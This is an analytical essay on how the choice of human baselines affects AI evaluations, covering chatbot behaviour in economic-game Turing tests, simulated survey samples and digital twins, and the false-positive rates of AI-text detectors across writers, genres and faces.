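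Evidence about how someone produced an answer avoids much of this bias, which is a good reason to follow Xu and Malkin's advice to record keystrokes. A fluent writer who types every word leaves a very different record from someone who pastes in a finished paragraph. But honest people sometimes draft an answer elsewhere and paste it in, and dishonest ones can retype a chatbot's reply.

Preventing AI use may be simpler on some platforms. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. This could be chance, since there were so few suspected cases to begin with, but the request is easy to make. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the answers got worse.

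Witnesses in live conversation tests are probably less likely to consult a chatbot, because they have only seconds to answer and little to gain from it. Jones and Bergen also used Prolific for their crowd workers and blocked pasting. The risk is greater for benchmarks built from written answers, where people work alone and are paid the same whether or not they write the text themselves.

### People who pick up a model's words

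A human baseline can become more like model output even if every participant is honest, because people may be starting to talk more like language models. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked for 34 words that models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "surpass", in unscripted podcasts about science and technology. They compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with 11 million from afterwards. They chose unscripted speech because a model might have written a speaker's script.

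Only 20 of the 34 words appeared in the podcasts. Fourteen became more common and six less common. "Surpass" rose from about 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, while "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. Overall, use of the words showed a moderate but statistically significant rise, and their synonyms showed no such change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes stronger evidence from about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. That analysis estimated how often people would have used the words without ChatGPT, and attributed the increase to the model. Some speakers in the talks may have been reading text that a model helped write, but this is less likely in the podcasts.

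The effect on a short conversation must be tiny so far. The figures that Anderson and colleagues give add up to about 214 uses of the 20 words per million spoken words before 2022 and 223 afterwards. The later rate is roughly one word in 4,500, and a witness in a five-minute chat would usually type fewer than a hundred words. People may have picked up other habits from models, but a list of words can't detect those.

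Large collections of writing are more vulnerable because a program can count rare words across thousands of documents. Researchers also have more trouble separating people's new habits from direct use of a model in these collections. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

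A human baseline should exclude answers that a chatbot wrote for a crowd worker, but it should include people who have started saying "delve", because the reference population now includes people who talk that way. An evaluator who removed them would be comparing the machine with how people spoke in 2021.

Old recordings have a similar drawback. All three existing collections in the speech test appeared before ChatGPT, so its words can't have influenced them, but they are also slightly dated. Their age probably matters much less than the acting. For a benchmark of written English, however, an evaluator may have to choose between older texts that people certainly wrote and recent ones that better represent how people write today.

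## Human variety in behavioural benchmarks

A benchmark that compares one human answer with one machine answer at a time ignores how much people's answers differ, even if it draws on thousands of genuine, up-to-date human answers. Suppose 60% of people answer a question with A and 40% with B, and a machine always answers A. A judge sees one answer from a random person and one from the machine, and picks the answer that is more common among people. The machine wins whenever the person says B, which is 40% of the time. When the person says A, the two answers match and the judge has to guess. The machine's win rate is 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%.

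No ordinary group of people behaves like this machine, which always answers A. Twenty people drawn at random would all answer A only about 4 times in 100,000 (0.6²⁰). Yet a machine that copied people perfectly, answering A 60% of the time and B 40%, would win only 50% of its comparisons, so the judge prefers the machine that always answers A even though it is the worse imitation.

Suppose a judge sees one human answer and one machine answer, picks the one more common among people as the human's, and guesses when they match. A machine that always gives the most common human answer, whose share is *m*, will be picked as the human 1 − *m*/2 of the time. That is 70% when *m* is 0.6 and 95% when *m* is 0.1, so this rule favours an unvarying machine most when people vary most. A judge who knew the machine always gave that answer would treat any other answer as human. When *m* is 0.6, that judge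 would correctly pick the human 70% of the time from the same pairs of answers.

### ChatGPT among the students

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) scored chatbots by how common their choices were among people. The chatbots filled in a personality questionnaire and played six games that economists use to study traits such as generosity and trust.

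| Game | What the player decides |
|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of a sum to give away |
| Ultimatum | What split to propose, or the smallest offer to accept (after a refusal, neither player gets anything) |
| Trust | How much to hand to a partner, which then triples, or how much of the tripled sum to return |
| Public goods | How much to put into a pot that pays each of four players half its total |
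| Bomb risk | How many of 100 boxes to open, when one hides a bomb that destroys the winnings |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them, over five rounds |

The human baseline for the games was 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students who had played them on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. Another 19,719 people had taken the personality test. The data covered more than 50 countries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Mei and colleagues call ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4, played each role 30 times in separate sessions.

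For each role, the researchers repeatedly drew one chatbot action and one human action at random and, without using a human judge, calculated which was more common among the human players. They also compared humans with other humans, using 10,000 draws, to see what an ordinary person would score. The table gives the averages over all games.

| Player compared with a random human | More typical | Equally typical | Less typical |
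|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| ChatGPT-3 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| Another human | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |

By this standard ChatGPT-4 passed and ChatGPT-3 failed. ChatGPT-4 even did better than the humans, as a machine that favours common answers should.

ChatGPT-4's offers in the ultimatum game show the effect most clearly. It proposed an equal split in every session, which was also the most common human proposal. Its offer was more typical than the human's in about 66% of comparisons and tied in the other 34%. The ties imply that only about a third of people proposed an equal split. The chance that 30 people drawn at random would all do so is far below one in a trillion.

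The prisoner's dilemma gave the opposite result. People cooperated 45% of the time in the first round and ChatGPT-4 cooperated 92% of the time, so it usually made the choice that was less common among people. Counting ties as half a win, it scored about 27%. A machine that always defected would have scored about 73%. Yet the two machines' choices differ from people's by almost the same amount, with total variation distances of 0.47 and 0.45. The score depends heavily on which human choice the machine makes too often.

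The chatbots' choices were narrow in other games too. Many people gave nothing in the dictator game, returned nothing as the partner in the trust game or put nothing in the common pot, but neither chatbot ever did. ChatGPT-4 usually invested half its money in the trust game, where people tended towards one extreme or the other. It lost most of those comparisons because few people invested a moderate amount, which made its choice atypical.

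Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a machine that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every time, and that a judge who knew its habits would identify it. They thought giving the judge this knowledge was less in the spirit of Turing's game. Withholding it seems reasonable when the judge is meeting a chatbot for the first time, but judges who play often would learn the machine's habits, just as they would learn to recognise a shy teenager who kept appearing.

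Their other, stronger defence is that most of the human data has one choice per person, so its variety comes from differences between people, whereas the chatbot's 30 choices all come from one source. A single student who played 30 times might also propose an equal split every time. ChatGPT-4's narrow range of choices is therefore compatible with behaving like *a* person, which is roughly what Mei and colleagues claimed. This narrowness becomes a serious fault if someone uses a thousand copies of ChatGPT-4 to represent a thousand people. In a University of Michigan interview about the study, Jared Wadley reports that it matters in product design, policymaking and education, where people's preferences differ.

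### Four more models

*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) extended the games to five families of chatbots. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Qwen and Llama five decisions from four of the games. It compared 100 answers per decision with Mei and colleagues' human data.

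Their pass mark was easier to reach because a model's choice only had to be at least as typical as the human's in over half of the comparisons. Based on the averages in the earlier study, one random human compared with another would score about 61% by this measure. A machine that always made the most common choice would score 100%.

Wang and colleagues also measured how widely each model's choices varied. They divided the standard deviation of its answers by the range of permitted answers and averaged the result over the five decisions.

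| Source | Spread of choices | Turing tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.218 | 2 |
| People | 0.231 | – |

Llama varied almost as much as people did but failed most often. GPT-4o passed every test, although it always gave away exactly $50 in the dictator game and would always accept $1 in the ultimatum game.

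Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models can behave like people and less capable ones fall short. They may be right, because Llama's choices could be about as varied as people's and still fall on options that people rarely pick. But the scoring alone would also produce this pattern, since a model that strays from the most common answer loses some of its comparisons. With only four models, the test can't separate the two explanations.

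A second experiment shows how lenient the method can be. The models made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts and received a score from 0 to 1 for how well the decisions fitted a single consistent set of preferences. When the choices involved risk, GPT-4o and DeepSeek both averaged 1.000, significantly higher than the people they were compared with. All four models still passed the Turing test on these scores. A perfect score was probably common enough among people to count as typical, so a model could pass even if it was more consistent than people were on average.

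### Simulating a sample

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for behavioural science tasks, groups Mei and colleagues' work with an earlier study as variations on the Turing test. In that study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) proposed the *Turing Experiment*, a harder test in which a model has to reproduce the results of a study with many participants. Turing's game requires it to imitate only one person, and they point out that this could be whichever person is convenient for the machine to imitate.

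Aher and colleagues varied their simulated participants by changing the names in the prompt. They combined "Mr." or "Ms." with 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups. A typical prompt described an offer that Mr. Wagner had made to Ms. Huang in the ultimatum game, and the model completed the sentence stating whether she accepted. The classic experiments were almost certainly in the model's training data, so the researchers also invented new versions of three of the four they tried, to avoid testing the model on results it had already seen.

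The largest model in the first experiments followed human behaviour quite closely. Its simulated players almost always accepted half or more of the $10 and rarely accepted $1 or less, while the smallest model's players accepted good and bad offers equally often. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 participants kept giving electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people in the original. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

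Changing the names produced variety, though perhaps not the right kind. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted it from a man about 20% of the time. The acceptance rates for these two kinds of pair hardly overlapped. Human studies have found differences between men and women in this game, but not consistently. If a model made groups too different from each other and the people within each group too similar, the combined results could still look suitably varied.

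The fourth experiment, on the *wisdom of crowds*, showed a clearer failure. The median of many people's guesses is often close to the truth even though most of the guesses aren't. In Francis Galton's 1907 example, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median was 9 pounds off, but the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants ten general-knowledge questions. With the more recent models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most participants gave exactly the right answer, even to obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium (660°C). On the five questions with human results, the middle half of these models' answers were identical. Aher and colleagues call this the *hyper-accuracy distortion*. They suspect that training models to be truthful causes it, because earlier models didn't show it. GPT-4 also wrote them a story in which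 a five-year-old divides the distance to the moon by the speed of a car and gets 3,982 hours.

Mei and colleagues' scoring might have rewarded hyper-accuracy. People's wrong guesses are scattered over many numbers, so the right number can be the most common answer even if few people know it. A model that gave it every time would then win or tie every comparison. The Turing Experiment can detect hyper-accuracy because it compares the spread of the guesses as well as the middle.

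### Six tasks for human judges

Human judges who see one answer at a time can't notice that a machine repeats itself across answers either. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. A judge usually saw one response or one conversation and was asked whether it came from a human or a machine. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in October 2026, but the figures here are from its 2025 preprint.

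| Task | Humans judged human | Machines judged human | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67% | 54% | 13 |
| Saying the first word a cue brings to mind | 58% | 53% | 5 |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 13 |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 39% | 16 |
| Naming three things in an image | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 13 |

The people in the baseline did not seem very human to the judges either. Judges barely did better than guessing when a person named the objects in a picture, presumably because a list like "dog, ball, grass" gives almost no clue about who or what produced it. The judges may not have understood the eye movements they were shown. When the researchers placed one image's eye movements over a different image as a check, judges were right only 50% of the time.

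Zhang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on many human and machine answers. For image descriptions, the classifier recognised 72% of the human ones and 83% of the machine ones without seeing the images, while human judges recognised 67% and 46%. Human judges did better than a classifier on this task when the classifier had only as many examples as people had received in a separate training exercise, because a judge needs many answers to learn what a machine tends to say.

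Human judges and the classifier disagreed sharply about the chatbot Blenderbot. Human judges called it human 67% of the time when it talked to another AI, compared with 64% for people talking to each other. The classifier, however, detected it more easily than any other conversation model. Blenderbot may have written very ordinary sentences too often, a pattern that would be hard to notice in one conversation but obvious across hundreds. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the disagreement could have other causes, since the classifier judged single sentences while people read whole conversations.

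Live questioning also changed the results. In a three-party version on a phone app, judges identified GPT-3.5 every time. In 188 further trials against a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled, they were not always right, but they were more accurate in longer conversations.

### Measuring the whole mixture

An evaluator can capture variety by collecting many answers from people and from the machine, then comparing the two distributions. The next table compares three hypothetical machines on the earlier question, which 60% of people answer with A. The first machine always answers A, the second answers A at random 60% of the time, and the third gives each person's own answer.

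| Machine | Win rate when the commoner answer wins | Total variation distance from people | Agreement with each person's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | 0.4 | 60% |
| A or B at random, 60:40 | 50% | 0 | 52% |
| Each person's own answer | 50% | 0 | 100% |

The distance correctly penalises the first machine, but it doesn't distinguish the second from the third. The second machine produces the right mixture of answers but doesn't match them to the people who give them, so it can predict the result of a vote but not how one voter will choose. The measure in the last column does distinguish the third machine, but it wrongly ranks the unvarying first machine above the random second one.

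Total variation distance can also be too strict for amounts of money. If everyone gives away $50, a machine that always gives $49 and a machine that always gives nothing are both at the maximum distance of 1. Measures of how far answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other are more sensible here, because they give the first machine a much smaller distance than the second.

SimBench, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses total variation distance to compare a model's predicted distribution of answers with the human one across 20 datasets of human behaviour. A model scores zero if its prediction is only as close to the human distribution as an even split over all the options. The machine that always answers A would score far below zero, because an even split is only 0.1 from the human distribution. The best model in the original study scored about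 41 out of 100. Training models to follow instructions generally improved scores on questions where people agreed and lowered them on questions where people were divided. This fits Aher and colleagues' suspicion that training a model to be a good assistant can make it worse at simulating a group of people.

Free text is harder because two people rarely write the same paragraph, so an evaluator can't just count how often each one occurs. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, dealt with this by reducing each text to two numbers: the average of many human ratings of how typical it is, and the probability the model assigns to it, adjusted for length. A classifier then uses both numbers to separate human texts from the model's.

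Their score, HUSE, is twice the classifier's error rate. It is about 1 if the classifier can only guess, and 0 if it never makes a mistake. The classifier uses people's ratings to detect nonsense and the model's probabilities to detect a lack of variety, because a repetitive model assigns very high probability to its own texts and very low probability to many human texts. Hashimoto and colleagues found that making a model choose safer words made its text more typical but less diverse. A test that used only the human ratings would have counted this as progress. The main practical drawback of HUSE is that it needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

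### Copies of particular people

Evaluators can try to add variety by giving each simulated participant a different persona. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, changing the persona's sex, age, education, ethnicity or occupation significantly altered a model's decisions in 36% of the comparisons for the economic games. These changes did not necessarily bring the decisions closer to those of the people described. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that male and female personas can shift a model's answers in the same direction, and that a model with a persona tends to sound like an outsider describing a group. Writers rarely state their own demographics, so a model mostly learns about groups from what others write about them. Collins doubted that this kind of second-hand knowledge could make someone pass as an insider.

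A *digital twin* is a more ambitious simulation, in which a model is given detailed information about one real person and must answer as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) built such simulations from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They also had the participants answer the same survey twice, two weeks apart, because it would be unfair to expect a model to match a person's answers more closely than that person matches their own.

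In Park and colleagues' study, people repeated about 81% of their answers when retested, and the simulations matched about 69%. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the headline result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. This *retest ceiling* separates the model's errors from people's ordinary inconsistency, but it doesn't penalise a lack of variety. If 60% of people answer A and people repeat themselves 80% of the time, a machine that always answers A scores 60/80, or 75%, without using any information about individuals. The 85% is therefore easier to judge beside the 71% that the simulations reached with only demographic information, since the comparison shows that the interviews added about 14 points.

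In 19 studies, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins built from detailed survey data about each person. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own was only 0.20, so a twin's answers accounted for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people on a typical question. Yet the twins were about 75% accurate by a measure of how close their answers were to the person's. A twin can get close to most people just by staying near the average, and simulations based only on demographics were about as accurate. The detailed data did improve the correlation, which shows that the twins had learned a little about individuals.

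The 0.20 correlation also needs to be compared with a retest ceiling, the correlation between people's own answers on two occasions. If that ceiling were 0.7 (an invented figure), a twin would reach about 29% of it, which is better than 0.20 suggests but still far from reproducing the person's answers.

### When the average is enough

Some researchers need only the average effect of a treatment, not simulated participants who match individuals or vary as much as real people do. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict how people would respond in 70 American survey experiments. They averaged its predictions for each experimental condition and found that the predicted differences between conditions correlated with the real ones at 0.85. Someone choosing which of ten messages to test on real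 people could find such predictions very useful, even if the simulated participants were much too alike.

A lack of variety can also be desirable. Few people would want a chatbot that helps settle disputes to reproduce the full range of human generosity, which includes people who keep everything for themselves. Wadley's interview suggests that ChatGPT's unusual altruism could increase trust in it for negotiation and caregiving. Aher and colleagues make a similar point about distortions in general. A teacher, for example, may prefer a model with less gender bias than the population has.

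These arguments are convincing when a decision depends only on an average, but it often depends on more. A policy that pleases half the population and angers the other half can have an average effect of zero, and a simulation that got only the average right would make it look harmless.

Even planning an experiment requires a realistic estimate of how much people's responses vary. Aher and colleagues suggest that simulations could help researchers design costly studies, which includes deciding how many people to recruit. The number needed to detect a given difference between two groups grows with the square of the standard deviation. In Wang and colleagues' games, the standard deviation of people's choices was about 4.3 times that of GPT-4o's. A researcher who used GPT-4o's answers to plan such a study could recruit only about one eighteenth of the people needed.

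## Detection experiments and the choice of human writing

Averages can also mislead in tests of detectors, the programs that schools, publishers and websites use to find machine-written text. A detector might rarely mislabel journalists' writing as machine-written but often mislabel students' writing, and its maker could still truthfully advertise a low average error rate.

In a detection experiment, researchers collect human and machine items, give both to a detector (a program or a person), and count two kinds of error. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human items that the detector attributes to a machine. The *false-negative rate* is the share of machine items that it attributes to a person. Most programs give each text a score and flag it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

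Researchers calculate the false-positive rate from the human texts alone, so it depends on which human texts they chose. In an invented example, a detector wrongly flags 1% of journalists' articles and 20% of essays by students writing in a second language. If the human side of a test set is 95% journalism and 5% student essays, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, and the student essays account for just over half of the false positives.

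A teacher runs the detector on 100 essays from a class of second-language students. AI wrote 10 of the essays, and the detector catches 9 of those. How much the teacher should trust a flag depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (journalists) | 9 | 0.9 | 91% |
| 1.95% (test set) | 9 | 1.8 | 84% |
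| 20% (these students) | 9 | 18 | 33% |

Two in three flagged essays would be honest work, but a teacher who relied on the published 1.95% would expect only about one in six to be.

### Where the human texts come from

Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, reviewed 73 studies and found that researchers mostly take their human texts from whatever collection is available. The human and machine texts may then differ in ways unrelated to who wrote them. In Kirichenko's collection of 1,882 Russian documents, knowing a document's source was typically enough to separate the human texts from the machine ones perfectly. A detector could do well on such a collection just by recognising the sources.

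A strict brief, a house style or a website's template also narrows a writer's choice of words. Kirichenko argues that this makes human text look more like a machine's. To see whether writing conditions matter by themselves, Kirichenko had language models write on the same 45 tasks under different instructions, then scored the results in four ways. The instructions shifted all four scores, three in one direction and one in the other. This is only indirect evidence about people, since models wrote the texts.

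Researchers also have to be sure that people wrote the human texts. Most use texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which avoids the AI-written answers that crowd workers sometimes submit. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) adds a second check. An open detector flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, or about 8%. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged only 2, neither of them among the 1,593. The open detector's flags were therefore almost certainly false positives. The choice of detector can evidently matter as much as the choice of human texts.

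### Writers in a second language

The best-known evidence that detectors treat groups of writers differently is now mostly of historical interest. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

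Liang and colleagues blame *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words in a text. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because its words are predictable, and so does the writing of someone with a limited English vocabulary. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, the detectors flagged 57% of them on average, up from 5%. This fits the perplexity explanation, but the flags weren't simply mistakes, because ChatGPT had helped write the essays.

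The two groups of writers differed in age, country and essay question as well as first language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and some of the candidates had probably rehearsed stock phrases for the exam. Detectors might also have flagged native speakers' essays more often if those writers had prepared in the same way.

Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, disputed the finding. Chambers and Kelley (2026) write in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that the company reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

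Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, provide stronger evidence against a gap in current commercial detectors. They studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, including three years of applications that predate ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these earlier applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence that the rate was higher for international applicants or people who had taken the TOEFL or a similar test.

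GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but they used their own data and got similar results from Pangram. A more serious limitation is that applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than most people who take the TOEFL. With error rates this low, the researchers had only a few dozen false positives to compare, so they could have missed a modest gap.

Their figures also depend on whether errors are counted per essay or per applicant, and on which verdicts count as errors. GPTZero flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of individual essays in the years before ChatGPT, but between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants, because each applicant submitted several essays. At a rate of 0.2% per essay, a student who handed in 20 essays over a degree would have about a 4% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors were independent. If the errors depend on a person's style,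 fewer students would be falsely accused, but some would be accused several times. Pangram flagged between 6% and 12% of applicants in those same years when the researchers also counted its "mixed" verdict, which means part human and part AI.

Other recent work suggests that some detectors still have this problem. Kirichenko cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues, who tested 16 detection systems and found that English learners were more likely to be flagged. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. For manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four of the simplest detectors flagged nearly everything, so their default thresholds were useless for this kind of writing. Without native speakers for comparison, the study can't show whether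 the detectors treated the two groups differently.

Park and colleagues' study shows how much editing can change false-positive rates. They compared authors' drafts with versions corrected by a native-speaking editor. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, wrongly flagged 25% of the drafts and 32% of the edited versions as AI-generated, while another, MAGE, wrongly flagged 17% of the drafts and 8% of the edited versions. An evaluator could therefore use the same authors and the same research and still get a different false-positive rate by collecting published papers instead of drafts. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the data, which has an interest in how detectors treat edited text.

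### Reviews, novels and résumés

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one open detector, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020. The results varied by genre as well as by detector.

| Genre | Human passages | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 31% |
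| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Blogs | 200 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| News | 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Novels | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 53% |
| Résumés | 192 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |

Half of the passages are excerpts from novels, which GPTZero rarely flagged. It flagged about 0.7% of all the passages, less than a third of its rate on Amazon reviews. A shop that relied on the overall figure when removing fake reviews would greatly underestimate how often GPTZero flags human-written ones.

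These rates may also make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages on which they measured the errors. A buyer usually doesn't know the best threshold for the texts they will check. The researchers also tried fixed thresholds, and Pangram still made almost no errors on the longer passages.

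Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages by 99 well-known writers, divided equally among blogs, fiction and science. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages (10%) but only 3 of the other 330 (1%). Its overall false positive rate was 4%, but a different share of fiction could have produced any rate from 1% to 10%.

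Even "fiction" is too broad a category. Originality.ai flagged 10% of Epoch's fiction but only 0.3% of Jabarian and Imas's novels. Epoch used published short stories available online, while the novels were all from before 2000 and came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books. The detector versions and thresholds also differed, so the age of the writing may not explain the whole difference.

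*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from research abstracts, Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. If those texts are independent, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.6% for Epoch's 495 passages, but each author supplied five of them. If a detector flags either all or none of an author's work, there are effectively only 99 observations, and the limit rises to about 3%. Neither collection provides evidence about the rate for kinds of writers it leaves out, such as second-language students.

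A 2023 study by Dalalah and Dalalah found that the literature-review sections of academic papers were especially prone to false positives, according to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The review suggests that the formal, formulaic style of these sections resembles a language model's. However, the detectors in Epoch's test flagged at most 1 of 165 passages of scientific writing, so formal prose alone no longer seems to cause many false positives in commercial detectors.

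Some autistic writers have also reported false accusations, and one student attributed hers to her "formulaic" style. Chambers and Kelley tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to identify GPT-2 text, using about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it may not apply to current detectors.

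That program, or a closely related one, is also the RoBERTa detector in the other two studies. It flagged under 2% of Reddit posts, between 31% and 78% of Jabarian and Imas's passages, and 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts. Chambers and Kelley flagged any Reddit post that scored above 0.5, while Jabarian and Imas's thresholds were all above 0.96, so a stricter threshold can't explain the low rate for Reddit posts. Either the detector's false-positive rate depends heavily on the kind of writing, or the researchers used different versions of the detector. In either case, none of these rates can be treated as RoBERTa's overall false-positive rate.

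### Readers who know how chatbots write

Some people are excellent at detecting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. The four who didn't use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones. They could hardly tell the difference, but were fairly confident in their answers. On the same 60 articles, the five who often used chatbots to write or edit flagged 93% of the machine-written ones and only 3% or 4% of the human ones.

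The five frequent users went on to judge 300 articles in total, half of them written by humans. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when they mistook an AI-generated article for a human-written one.

Voting hid some large individual errors. Across all 150 human articles, individual readers' false-positive rates ranged from about 1% to 12%. In one batch of 30, a single reader wrongly flagged nine human articles, but the majority flagged none. A teacher who is good at spotting AI but works alone might make many more false accusations than the panel did.

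Russell and colleagues didn't choose their five frequent users at random. They noticed that one daily user was nearly perfect at detecting machine-written articles, then recruited four people with similar backgrounds. Their result shows that some people can do this very well, but not that most frequent users can. Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot use didn't help crowd workers in live conversation tests, but those judges saw only about four short replies from each witness, while Russell's readers had a whole article and had worked closely with machine-written prose.

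All the human articles came from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, so professional writers and editors had removed many of the clichés that the readers associated with AI. The readers looked for words that chatbots overuse, formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic conclusions. A student who has learned English from model essays might use all three. Russell and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to other kinds of writing. An easy test would be to give the same five readers TOEFL essays written before 2022.

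Isley and colleagues tested five admissions officers on essays from their own programme. Given one human essay and one AI essay, an officer would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time. But the essays came from 2023 and 2024, when nobody could be certain who had written them, so the researchers used GPTZero's classifications as the correct answers. The human baseline was therefore the set of essays that GPTZero had classified as human. If an officer correctly identified an AI essay that GPTZero had classified as human, the study would have counted a false positive.

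### Faces

The choice of human items also matters for pictures. In 2022, Nightingale and Farid tested whether people could tell photographs of faces from faces generated by StyleGAN2, an image model. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people judged white AI faces to be human more often than photographs of white people. For faces that were not white, people judged about half of both the AI images and the photographs to be human.

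Miller and colleagues then ran an experiment using only white faces, with 124 white American adults as judges. The judges rated 66% of the AI faces and 51% of the photographs as human. An evaluator who saw only this experiment might conclude that AI faces look more real than photographs, but one who had used only photographs of Black and Asian people would probably have found no difference.

The likely reason is that the developers trained StyleGAN2 mostly on photographs of white people, so it produced more convincing white faces. The model's white faces also tended to be more average than real ones, and judges took this as a sign that the faces were human. A chatbot gains the same advantage by always giving the most common answer.

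### Conversations as test items

Detection experiments can use conversations too. *Inverse Turing Bench* gives automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2026 experiments and has them pick the human witness in each pair. GPTZero did best, with 89% correct when given only the witnesses' messages. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, did less well but much better than the people who had judged the live games.

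| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona of the introverted teenager lowered the language models' accuracy by more than 35 points. This was a bigger drop than people had, but the models were still more accurate. The persona made little difference to GPTZero, but GPTZero was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that both language models identified every time. The benchmark's researchers conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

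The overall scores therefore depend on the mix of machine witnesses. The researchers report results for each machine but not for each group of human witnesses, who were all psychology students or paid crowd workers typing short messages to a suspicious stranger in early 2025. If a judge were right about 95% of the pairs with students and 70% of those with crowd workers (invented figures), its score would depend on the proportion of each in the benchmark. In the sample pair that the researchers print, one witness mentions a San Diego beach and the other a taco restaurant in nearby Chula Vista, details that would rarely come up in conversations with people elsewhere.

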